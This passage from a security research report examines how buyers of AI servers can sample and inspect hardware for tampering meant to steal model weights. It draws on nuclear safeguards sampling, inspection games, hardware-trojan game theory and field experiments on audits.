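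This is easier for management nodes than for spine switches. About a third of the switches in a typical two-layer network are in the spine, which would be roughly 2,000 of the 6,144 in the design by Araujo and colleagues. That design has eight parallel networks, so no single spine switch carries all of a GPU's traffic. A buyer with limited time should therefore probably start with the management nodes.

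Nuclear inspectors have a method for dividing their effort between items of unequal importance. Those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sort containers of nuclear material into strata, or groups of similar items, and draw a separate sample from each. In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives the sample size for a stratum as

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

where N is the number of items, x is the average amount of material in each, M is the total amount whose loss the inspectors want to detect, and β is the acceptable probability of missing it. M/x is the number of containers an evader would have to empty, which corresponds to the number of tampered servers. The formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr found that in all relevant cases it is at most three samples too high.

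In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium in each. An evader who wants 1,500 kg must empty 75 of them, so inspectors check 470 for a 95% chance of finding at least one emptied container. In another, a store has 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. An evader must empty 22 to get 8 kg, and inspectors check 48.

The 8 kg is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that critics think a bomb could take between an eighth and a half of the IAEA's figures. If 1 kg were enough, the formula would require 243 checks in that store instead of 48. The plan therefore depends on a good estimate of what the evader needs.

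The evader gains nothing by taking a little from each stratum. In an IAEA example of a plant with seven strata, an evader takes 600 kg from each of the two largest and 300 kg from each of three others. Inspectors have about a 30% chance of missing the loss in each of the two largest strata, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five. The IAEA also calculated the best sample sizes against an evader who chooses the plan that is hardest to detect, and the results were almost the same, for example 479 checks instead of 470.

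Suppose a cluster has 10,000 ordinary servers and 200 management nodes, and an attacker needs to tamper with either 100 of the servers or just one of the nodes. By the formula, the buyer must open 296 servers and 190 nodes to have a 95% chance of detecting either attack, and may as well open the other ten nodes. If the buyer instead drew the same number of machines, 486, at random from all 10,200, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of including a single tampered node.

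This works only if the units in a stratum are equally useful to the attacker. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines the equivalent problem with nuclear containers. The IAEA's plans assume every container in a stratum holds the average amount, but the amounts vary. An evader who could choose the fullest containers would need fewer of them, so the sample would be too small. In a cluster, a storage server with a complete copy of the weights should be in a different stratum from servers that each hold a small part.

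Inspectors can also use different checks for different threats. Baker explains that IAEA inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch large thefts from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch small thefts from many. A server buyer could similarly run a quick check on every unit and examine only a sample slowly. Detecting a single implant would then depend mostly on the quick check, which a careful attacker will design the implant to pass.

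### Rules that take many chips to break

Research on verifying international AI agreements uses the same mathematics and reaches much more encouraging results. Shavit's scheme is meant to catch large training runs that break agreed rules. Each AI chip would record the weights in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for traces of a forbidden run or signs of tampering. The number of chips they must examine in each monitoring period is at least

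s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

Here p is the desired probability of detection, C is the number of chips the owner has, H is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, a is how many of those operations a chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. H/(aT) is the number of chips the run uses, and dividing it by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The term with e is the probability that a chip makes at least one record during a monitoring period of Tm days, if it averages f records a day.

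For the table, Shavit assumes Nvidia H100 chips, a 90% chance of detection, 30-day monitoring periods and one record per chip every ten days. GPT-3 and PaLM are language models from OpenAI and Google, and the other rows are projections for larger training runs. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run within a year.

| Training run | Operations | Chips needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 100,000 owned | Inspections a year, 10 million owned |
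|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 operations if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the owner avoid detection, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Even stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%.

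Baker reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler formula. Baker assumes that the world has 2.5 billion suitable chips, which is meant as a very high estimate. For a 90% chance of detecting a violation that takes 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year. If the violation takes only 10,000 chips, they would have to examine about 580,000. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventory at nuclear facilities. Baker adds that random sampling works this well only when a violation involves many items and the total number of items is not vastly larger.

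Aarne and Petrie apply the idea to chip production in their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a proposed technology in which a security processor on each device proves how its owner has used the AI chip. They suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices, and calculate a 63% chance of catching an attacker who has compromised 1,000. The figure is right, but their footnote mistakenly gives 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the sampling rate and n the number of compromised devices, as the probability that none of them is sampled. That formula gives the probability that at least one is sampled. The probability of sampling none is (1 − p)^n, or 37%.

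All these results depend on the violator needing many chips. Training a large model takes a certain amount of computation, so an owner who uses fewer chips has to run them for longer. But a spy may need only one well-placed implant. In a stock of 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a training run that uses 4,030 of them. For the same chance of finding a single altered chip, they would have to examine 90,000. Testing one device in a thousand would catch a lone compromised device 0.1% of the time. Aarne and Petrie would combine this test with constant oversight of the factories and random assignment of chips to testing facilities.

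A missing chip is also easier to notice than an altered one. Avellar and Grunewald propose detecting smuggling by having owners send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office within a day or two. A chip that fails to arrive is a reason to investigate, but a chip with an implant could arrive on time with the correct serial number. Checks that hardware is present can also fail. According to a 2026 US indictment, smugglers linked to Supermicro put serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors.

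Repeated sampling improves the odds of finding an implant that stays in place. A buyer who opens a random 5% of the fleet every quarter has a 46% chance of catching a single implant within three years, assuming the check never misses one. Repetition helps mainly against attackers who need lasting access, since a thief may be able to copy the model weights before the second round.

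## Theory: when random inspection deters an attacker

A buyer who opens 3% of its servers will miss a single implant 97% of the time. The inspection may still be worthwhile if a 3% chance of being caught deters the attacker. Whether it does depends on how much the attacker would gain from an implant that stays hidden and lose from one that the buyer finds.

An inspection game is a mathematical model of this choice. An inspector decides what to check, and an opponent decides whether and where to cheat. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious studies to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned them. Researchers have since applied the same models to tax audits, fare evasion and nuclear safeguards.

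### The attacker's calculation

Let G be the attacker's gain if the implant stays hidden, L the loss if the buyer finds it, and d the overall probability of detection, which follows from the sampling formulas above. An attacker who stays away gains and loses nothing. An attack is worth (1 − d) × G − d × L on average, so it doesn't pay if

L/G ≥ (1 − d)/d

The same condition can be written as d ≥ G/(G + L). Avenhaus derives an equivalent rule for a state tempted to break an arms control treaty.

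With one implant, a perfect check and a 3% sample, d is 3%, and the loss must be at least 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times the gain. If the check detects only half of the implants in the sample, d falls to 1.5% and the ratio rises to about 66. If the attacker needs ten implants and the check is perfect, d is 26% and the ratio falls to about 2.8. The table gives the ratio for other samples from a large fleet.

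| Share of fleet opened | One implant, perfect check | One implant, 50% sensitivity | Ten implants, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 9.5 |
| 3% | 32 | 66 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that with 50% sensitivity, even a buyer who opens every server can't deter an attacker whose loss would be smaller than the gain. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses a game of this kind, in which an inspection catches a violator only with a certain probability. If that probability is below G/(G + L), more inspections cannot deter the attacker, and the buyer needs a more sensitive check.

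The formula also assumes that the buyer finds the implant before the attacker gains anything from it. If the attacker has already copied the model weights, they keep that gain even if the implant is found, and the condition becomes L/G ≥ 1/d. For a 3% sample, this raises the required ratio only from 32 to 33, but it makes a large difference for a thorough inspection. Opening every server and checking it perfectly before the cluster goes into use makes an attack pointless even for an attacker with nothing to lose. Doing the same afterwards deters only an attacker who would lose at least as much as the theft was worth.

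An implant meant for lasting access benefits the attacker for as long as it stays hidden, so the attacker cares about how soon the buyer will find it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, analyze this case for nuclear safeguards, which aim to deter states through the risk of early detection. In their model, the violator's gain grows until inspectors discover the violation, and a state obeys the rules if it expects to gain less before discovery than it would lose from being discovered. Suppose a buyer opens a random 5% of its fleet every quarter and the check is perfect. The attacker then runs a 5% risk of discovery for each quarter of access, so the implant is not worth placing if the loss from discovery would exceed the value of 20 quarters, or five years, of access. Opening 10% a quarter halves this threshold to two and a half years.

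Avenhaus and Krieger also compare a few large inspections with many small ones. Their example is a store with 100 sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel, where a violator breaks one seal. Inspectors can visit at the end of any of the first three quarters and always check every seal at the end of the year. To keep the expected time to detection at six months, they can check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits or 46 on each of three. A single large visit requires the fewest checks in total, provided that the violator can't predict when it will come. AI clusters have no complete check at the end of the year, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but a buyer that reinspects its fleet also has to choose between a few large inspections and many small ones.

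### Why both sides act at random

If a buyer always opens the servers in the first rack, an attacker will tamper with servers in the second. If the buyer never inspects, the attacker can tamper with any rack. If the buyer inspects everything, the attacker stays away, but the buyer is then tempted to stop paying for inspections, which makes an attack attractive again. One side will therefore want to change its plan whatever fixed plans the two adopt.

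The only stable outcome is one in which both sides act unpredictably, each choosing its probabilities so that the other can't do better by changing its own behavior alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections on public transport. Buying a ticket and risking a fine cost a passenger the same on average if inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is 20 times the fare, they should check one passenger in 20. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket settles at the cost of one check divided by the fine, where the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors.

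Munich's inspection rate was close to the one this formula gives, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone, and that the inspectors did not adjust enough for differences in when and how long people travel. A buyer of servers could have the same problem if its inspectors always came on Tuesdays or preferred the easiest racks to reach.

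In equilibrium, the inspector's probability of inspecting and the offender's probability of offending each depend only on the other side's gains and losses. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the odd result that a harsher punishment reduces inspections but not crime, because the inspector can inspect less often until crime is as tempting as before. The paper questions whether real people randomize so carefully, and replaces the two perfectly rational players with populations whose behavior evolves.

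In an example with invented numbers, opening a server buyer's whole fleet would cost $5 million, a hidden implant would do $500 million of damage, and an implant that the buyer finds would do none. The attacker needs one implant and, if the buyer finds it, would lose nine times what a successful attack would gain. The attacker is therefore indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the buyer opens 10% of the fleet. The buyer is indifferent between opening more servers and not when the chance of an attack is 1%, because opening another 1% of the fleet then costs $50,000 and prevents $50,000 of damage on average. In equilibrium, the buyer spends $500,000 on inspections and expects to lose $4.5 million to attacks.

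### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The buyer can do better by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection Games* (1995). Economists know it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In Stackelberg security games, the defender commits to a random schedule of guards or patrols, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target.

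In the example, the buyer could commit to opening slightly more than 10% of the fleet. An attack would then lose money on average, so a rational attacker would not attack, and the buyer would pay only for the inspections. Von Stengel (2014) proves a general version of this result in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The inspector commits to essentially the same inspection rate as in the equilibrium without commitment and gains because the violations stop, while the other side is no worse off.

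| Buyer's policy | Chance of attack | Inspection cost | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 10%, no commitment | 1% | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Commits to 9% | 100% | $0.45 million | $455 million |
| Commits to 11% | 0% | $0.55 million | none |
| Commits to 20% | 0% | $1 million | none |

The second row shows the danger of committing to too low a rate. At 9%, an attack is slightly profitable, so the attacker is certain to try it. Real buyers don't know the attacker's G and L well enough to find the threshold, so they should choose a rate well above their best estimate. In this example, doubling the rate from 10% to 20% costs only another $500,000.

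Maintaining the inspection rate is difficult because, if the policy works, inspectors open hundreds of clean servers a year and a finance department will ask why. Von Stengel notes that an inspector without the power to commit would stop inspecting once the other side obeyed the rules. False alarms strengthen the temptation to stop, since every check of a clean server might lead to an expensive investigation. A buyer could commit itself by writing the rate into a contract with a customer or insurer.

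The attacker also has to believe the announcement. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a device that randomly determines, with a verifiable probability, whether each inspection takes place. A public randomness beacon, such as the one in NoCherry, could serve as this device.

Karamuk and colleagues also calculate how large a penalty would deter a data holder from hiding one bad item. With a single honest draw, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain from hiding the item if auditors sample 10% of the items, and 19 times if they sample 5%. If the holder can secretly draw five 10% samples and present the best one, the chance of detection falls to one in 100,000 and the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain. No real penalty is likely to be that large. A server buyer should therefore never let a supplier withdraw a delivery after the draw and submit it again.

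A fixed number of inspections per year is also a poor commitment if the attacker can count them. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and each inspection catches only a violation in the same period. This roughly fits checks on arrival. Suppose a buyer receives four deliveries a year and can fully inspect one, while an attacker wants to tamper with one delivery and would lose nine times the gain if caught. By von Stengel's formula, the buyer should inspect the first delivery with a probability of 1/13. If it has not yet used its inspection, it should inspect the second with a probability of 1/12, the third with 1/11 and the fourth for certain. The attacker waits for the buyer to use its inspection. There is a 23% chance that this happens before the fourth delivery, and the attacker can then tamper with a later one with no risk of being caught.

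Inspecting each delivery independently, with a probability slightly above 10%, would deter this attacker all year. It would also require fewer inspections, averaging about 0.4 a year instead of one. Von Stengel suggests a similar change for treaties, which could specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomizing device instead of a number of inspections.

### Games about hardware trojans

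A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits that typically stays inactive until a certain condition triggers it. A laboratory cannot test a chip for every possible trojan, so it has to choose which ones to test for, and a malicious manufacturer will try to guess its choice. *Testing for Hardware Trojans* (Kamhoua, Rodriguez and Kwiat, 2014) was the first paper to model this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is always the other's gain.

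*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) works through a small example. The attacker inserts one of four trojans, which would do 1, 2, 4 or 12 units of damage. The defender can test for two of the four and always finds a trojan it tests for. If the defender finds the trojan, the attacker pays a fine of 8. The table shows the best strategy for each side, calculated from the paper's equations.

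| Damage if missed | How often the attacker inserts it | How often the defender tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 29% | 42% |
| 4 | 24% | 52% |
| 12 | 15% | 71% |

The attacker uses the most damaging trojan least often because the defender looks for it most often. With these strategies, the defender gains an average of 2.19 units per round. The two sides break even when the fine is about 3, and the attacker profits when it is lower.

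The attacker in this game has to insert a trojan, even at a loss. If the attacker could stay away, any fine above the break-even point would deter a rational one completely. A fine of 3 is enough, though it is only a quarter of the damage from the worst trojan, because at that fine the defender tests for that trojan about 80% of the time. A buyer who opens only a few percent of a fleet needs a much larger fine relative to the damage, with a ratio of 32 for a 3% sample.

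Saad and colleagues then used prospect theory to replace the perfectly rational players with ones who overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, as people do in psychology experiments. When both players' judgment was moderately distorted, the defender concentrated too heavily on the two worst trojans and the attacker switched to milder ones. The defender's average gain fell by 30%, to 1.54, and the break-even fine rose to about 4. When the defender's judgment was much more distorted than the attacker's, the gain fell by about 76%.

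The same distortion could help a buyer who inspects only a small sample. Under Saad and colleagues' formula, an attacker with the moderate distortion would treat a 3% chance of detection as about 15%. A loss of about 5.5 times the gain, rather than 32 times, would then be enough to deter the attack. Relying on this would be unwise against an intelligence service that employs people to calculate such risks. Saad and colleagues also invented the payoffs, because they had no data on real trojan attacks.

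Later games add practical complications. *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations* (Brahma, Njilla and Nan) includes the cost of testing, and *Strategic Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types* (Brahma, Nan and Njilla) groups the trojans into classes. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and describes a version in which the defender first learns the attacker's habits, which the attacker can exploit by pretending to be naive during the learning phase. It also points out that a real defender doesn't know whether anything is hidden, and proposes a game in which the number of hidden trojans may be zero. That is closer to the position of a server buyer, most of whose deliveries are probably clean.

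The fine is the hardest assumption to apply here. Saad and colleagues use it to represent legal penalties, the loss of the contract and damage to the manufacturer's reputation, and in their zero-sum game the defender receives it. This makes sense when the manufacturer is the attacker and has signed a contract. A spy who opens a crate at an airport has no contract with the buyer and will not pay a fine. Penalizing the supplier could still help indirectly, by giving it a reason to guard its factory and freight more closely.

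### Can inspection deter a state?

The deterrence condition requires values for G and L, which nobody outside the attacking service knows. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications these can be estimated only very roughly or not at all. They also recall a dispute at the IAEA over whether one detection probability could be used for several states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said that the administrators who wanted this were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Attackers who target servers also have different incentives, so a sampling rate that deters a criminal group or a cautious government may have no effect on a government that thinks the model weights could decide a war.

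A state may also expect to lose little because nobody can prove who placed the implant. The boards may have passed through a dozen companies in several countries, and the accused government will deny responsibility. Suppose the state would lose 100 times its gain if sanctioned, but other governments have only a 10% chance of blaming it. Its expected loss if the implant is found is then ten times the gain, far below the 32 times needed for deterrence with a 3% sample. If the attacker loses only the implant when it is discovered, a failed attempt just delays it. With a 30% chance of detection each time, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

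That calculation leaves out how the buyer would react. After finding one implant, the buyer would examine the rest of the fleet and watch later deliveries more closely, so a second attempt would be riskier than the first. The buyer can also make the attacker more likely to be blamed by recording who had custody of each unit and preserving any tampered unit as evidence. Even a record that only traces the tampering to one warehouse would help investigators.

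Discovery can hurt a state even if nobody identifies it as the attacker. An implant that works in a current AI server takes skill and time to develop, and once a laboratory has examined one, other buyers know what to look for. The investigation may also expose a bribed employee or a compromised supplier. Suppose an intelligence service has 19 implants of the same design in other companies' clusters, each still as valuable as a new one would be. If discovering a twentieth would expose the rest, the service risks losing 19 times what it hopes to gain. By the deterrence condition, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it, even without sanctions.

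This works only if the buyer tells others what it has found. A company that quietly replaces the server to protect its share price spares the attacker most of the loss. A commitment to share confirmed findings with other operators and the server's maker therefore adds to deterrence and takes almost no extra inspection time. It would do less against an attacker who designs a cheap implant for a single theft, because the implant has served its purpose once the weights are stolen. The buyer then has to depend more on finding the implant before the server goes into use.

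An attacker who gives up on tampering with servers may switch to another route, such as breaking in through software or recruiting an employee. Having an alternative makes the attacker easier to deter from hardware tampering, but that deterrence is worth less to the buyer. If the alternative is worth A to the attacker after its own risks and costs, tampering is the better choice only if (1 − d) × G − d × L is greater than A. Suppose the alternative is worth 80% as much as a hidden implant. With a 3% sample, a loss of about six times the gain is then enough to make the attacker switch, compared with about 32 times if there were no alternative. But the attacker still expects 80% of the implant's value, so the buyer may be only slightly safer.

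Displacing an attacker to another route is still useful if that route is more expensive, slower or easier to detect. A remote intruder leaves traces in network logs that an implant might not, and a recruited employee can confess. Once another route has become clearly more attractive to the attacker, the buyer also has a reason to stop spending on server inspections and spend the money on defending that route instead.

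The attacker can also change targets within the cluster. Avenhaus reports that inspectors who divide their work between groups of items should put more effort where cheating is more profitable, and that cheating will also be concentrated there. If a buyer inspects 20% of its servers but none of its switches, the attacker may just tamper with the switches instead. Replacement parts carry the same risk if they go uninspected.

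## Experiments on whether audits and inspections change behavior

The deterrence condition predicts what a calculating attacker will do. Experiments can test whether real people behave better when someone is more likely to check on them, but nobody appears to have run one on hardware implants. Such a trial would be very difficult. If attackers tampered with one delivery in 100 and inspections reduced this by 30%, researchers would need about 15,000 deliveries in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to know which deliveries contained an implant.

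The best available evidence comes from fields where cheating or carelessness is common enough to measure, such as public spending, taxes, workplace safety and pollution.

### Audits announced in advance

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes a trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Each village normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the national audit agency. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that the auditors would certainly come. To measure theft, a separate team of engineers dug ten sample holes in each road, estimated what the materials and labor had actually cost, and compared this with what the village had reported. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost in honest construction.

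About 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages without the announcement, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, and a difference that large would occur about 6% of the time if the audits had no effect. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts, the drop was 9.1 points and the statistical evidence was stronger. One adjustment for regional differences reduced the estimate for the roads alone to 4.8 points. The audits probably reduced theft, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

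The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. Some villages had an audit during construction and others only after the engineers had finished measuring, but theft fell by a similar amount in both groups.

Even villages that were certain of an audit lost almost a fifth of the money. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and there was rarely enough evidence to prosecute anyone. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Theft fell most where the village head faced an election within two years. In terms of the deterrence condition, the inspection rate was 100%, but the probability of a serious penalty was far lower.

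The audits cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that an audit probability of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but he did not test this.

A trial in Brazil was closer to the partial inspection that a server buyer would use. In May 2009, the federal audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. Zamboni and Litschig (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, estimate that the announcement raised the annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points, and the share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about 10 points. The announcement had no detectable effect on the quality of health services or on whether cash benefits went to eligible people.

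Danish taxpayers also responded to a stated risk of audit. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, report an experiment with more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them, and the following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters increased self-reported income, and did so more when they gave a higher audit probability. A previous audit also made people report more.

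The same experiment suggests that independent records can prevent more cheating than audits do. Danes evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authorities, compared with 37% of the income that only they reported. For servers, the maker's parts list and published firmware values are similar, in that the buyer can check what arrives against these separate records, but an attacker will prefer changes that they don't cover.

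### What changes after a visit

Since 2003, Brazil has also audited municipalities chosen by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used 983 of these audits to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those that had not. The previously audited group had 7.9% fewer corrupt acts, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Mismanagement, such as badly completed documents, did not clearly differ between the groups.

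The risk of an audit in this program was modest, between 8.6% and 26.4% per mayoral term depending on the state. Both groups faced the same risk of the next audit, so the 7.9% measures the effect of what municipalities learned from a previous visit. The whole program's effect could be larger, because the risk of an audit may also have restrained mayors whom auditors had never visited.

Avis and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fear of legal consequences. An audit raised the chance of a later police operation or corruption conviction by about 20%, and in their model, legal penalties account for 72% of the fall in corruption. News of audits also reduced corruption. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each audited neighboring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5%, but the researchers found no such effect where there were no local media. This gives some support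 to the case for server buyers publicizing confirmed implants.

Workplace inspections have also had lasting effects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms in dangerous Californian industries with 409 similar firms. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and their cost fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said the decline lasted at least five years.

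The inspectors had chosen firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to build a comparison group from firms of similar size in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate in its review of the study.

A later study of 13,251 hazardous workplaces across the United States used a true lottery and at first found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that serious injuries fell by 3% at the selected workplaces over about four years, or 4% at those that inspectors visited. A result this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report a 9% drop over five years for the same program in *Improving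 Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Part of the gap is probably because inspectors also visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within the next three years, which the lower estimate does not account for.

These safety studies are weaker evidence about deterrence than the trials on corruption and tax. An inspector can reduce injuries just by pointing out a hazard that the employer would like to fix, whereas an attacker already knows about the implant. Levine also told Congress that the California study did not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. The results are more relevant to a careless supplier, such as one that leaves finished servers in an unlocked warehouse.

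### When more inspections change little

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories, in a trial with 960 factories according to the research center J-PAL. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that the factories inspected more often complied only slightly more. An earlier version of the study reports that the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite these factories for violations, but no more likely to identify the extreme polluters.

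When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. According to a model by Duflo and colleagues, these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that US safety inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

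A server buyer can't copy this directly because it has no record of past tampering to predict the next case from. It can only favor inspecting the units where tampering would do the most damage, such as management nodes.

Extra visits are also of little use if inspectors look at the wrong thing. Olken compared the Indonesian auditors' scores with the engineers' measurements and found that villages with better paperwork scores had less money missing, but construction scores had no clear relation to the missing money. The engineers could estimate the theft because they dug into the road. A buyer who only photographs the top of a circuit board may similarly miss tampering.

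An inspector may also take bribes. Olken warns that villages could build relationships with their auditors over time, which a short trial would not reveal, and suggests rotating the auditors. Brazil sends teams of 10 to 15 well-paid auditors for only a week or two, which makes it harder for one person to hide a finding. A server buyer could likewise have two people examine each selected unit and rotate the pairs.

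### Moving to what nobody checks

The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and construction, but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Overall, 30% of the surveyed households had such work. Officials may have switched from one way of profiting from the project to another, although Olken could not rule out that they hired relatives because they trusted them.

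In a clearer example from Chile, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz's *Distortion by Audit Evidence from Public Procurement* found that audits made government bodies use fewer competitive auctions. Auctions are meant to limit favoritism, but auditors made more than twice as many checks on them as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many violations. According to the Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?*, auctions were also twice as likely to lead to a follow-up investigation. Officials could therefore reduce scrutiny by choosing direct contracts.

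Avis and colleagues found no similar shift in Brazil, where the mix of embezzlement, purchasing fraud and inflated invoices stayed about the same after an audit. This is possibly because the Brazilian agency also randomly selects which projects its auditors examine, so a mayor cannot easily tell which kind of spending is safe. This supports giving every type of equipment in a cluster some chance of inspection.

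### Do these results apply to hardware attackers?

The mayors, employers and taxpayers in these studies had known names and addresses. They were subject to the laws of the country that sent the inspectors, and most of them could expect to face inspectors again. The table compares the people and organizations that might tamper with a server.

| Possible attacker | Can the buyer identify it? | Can it be punished? | Will it face repeated checks? |
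|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manufacturer | Often, if the change was clearly made in production | Yes, through lost orders and damages | Yes, with every delivery |
| Freight handler | Only with good custody records | Yes, if local authorities cooperate | The freight company will, but the individual may not |
| Bribed technician | Often, from access and repair records | Yes, by dismissal or prosecution | Yes, while employed at the site |
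| Foreign intelligence agency | Seldom with proof | Rarely, and mainly through sanctions or exposure | Yes, but it chooses when to take part |

The contract manufacturer most resembles the subjects of the trials. It wants the next order, so it has reason to respond if the buyer announces an inspection rate and writes a penalty into the contract. The threat would be much weaker if the manufacturer's own government ordered the tampering, because refusing could be worse for the manufacturer than losing a foreign customer.

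A freight handler who lets someone open a crate overnight may never learn that the buyer inspects shipments, and may have changed jobs by the time the buyer finds an implant. The freight company is a better target for deterrence because it carries many shipments and can lose a contract.

The closest evidence on whether audits would deter a technician is discouraging. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that Brazil's audits did little to reduce corruption among ordinary officials, even though the law allows severe penalties and the same audits removed corrupt politicians from office. In the short term, only management practices improved, and only in very corrupt municipalities. An official who steals for personal gain also differs from a technician paid by a state. If exposure would cost the technician $1 million in lost earnings and time in prison, and the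 technician keeps the bribe either way, then at a 3% chance of exposure any bribe above $30,000 is worth taking on average. At a 30% chance, the bribe would have to exceed $300,000. An intelligence agency could still afford that, but the higher risk might deter some technicians who would have accepted at 3%.

The intelligence agency itself meets the fewest of these conditions. It will not lose an election over an implant, and it can use a different accomplice each time, so none of them faces repeated checks. After a few early successes, it may also wrongly conclude that the buyer's inspections are harmless. If each implant has a 10% chance of discovery, there is a 59% chance that the first five all stay hidden.

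Even if these results carried over, the effects would be modest. In these trials, a small reduction in widespread misconduct counts as a success, but one remaining implant may be enough to steal a model. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of an attack that does $500 million of damage, reducing that chance by 8%, as in the Brazilian lottery, would save $400,000 on average. A 31% reduction, as in Indonesia, would save about $1.5 million. Opening a tenth of the fleet costs $500,000 in that example, so with the Brazilian effect, the inspections would pay for themselves only if they also found some of the implants that attackers planted anyway.

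## Experiments on finding rare tampering among clean units

If inspections deter only some attackers, they must also find the implants that the others place. The work is monotonous because an inspector may examine thousands of clean servers for every tampered one, and may never see a tampered one. Psychologists studying similar tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumors in X-ray images, have found that people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

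### How rarity affects inspectors

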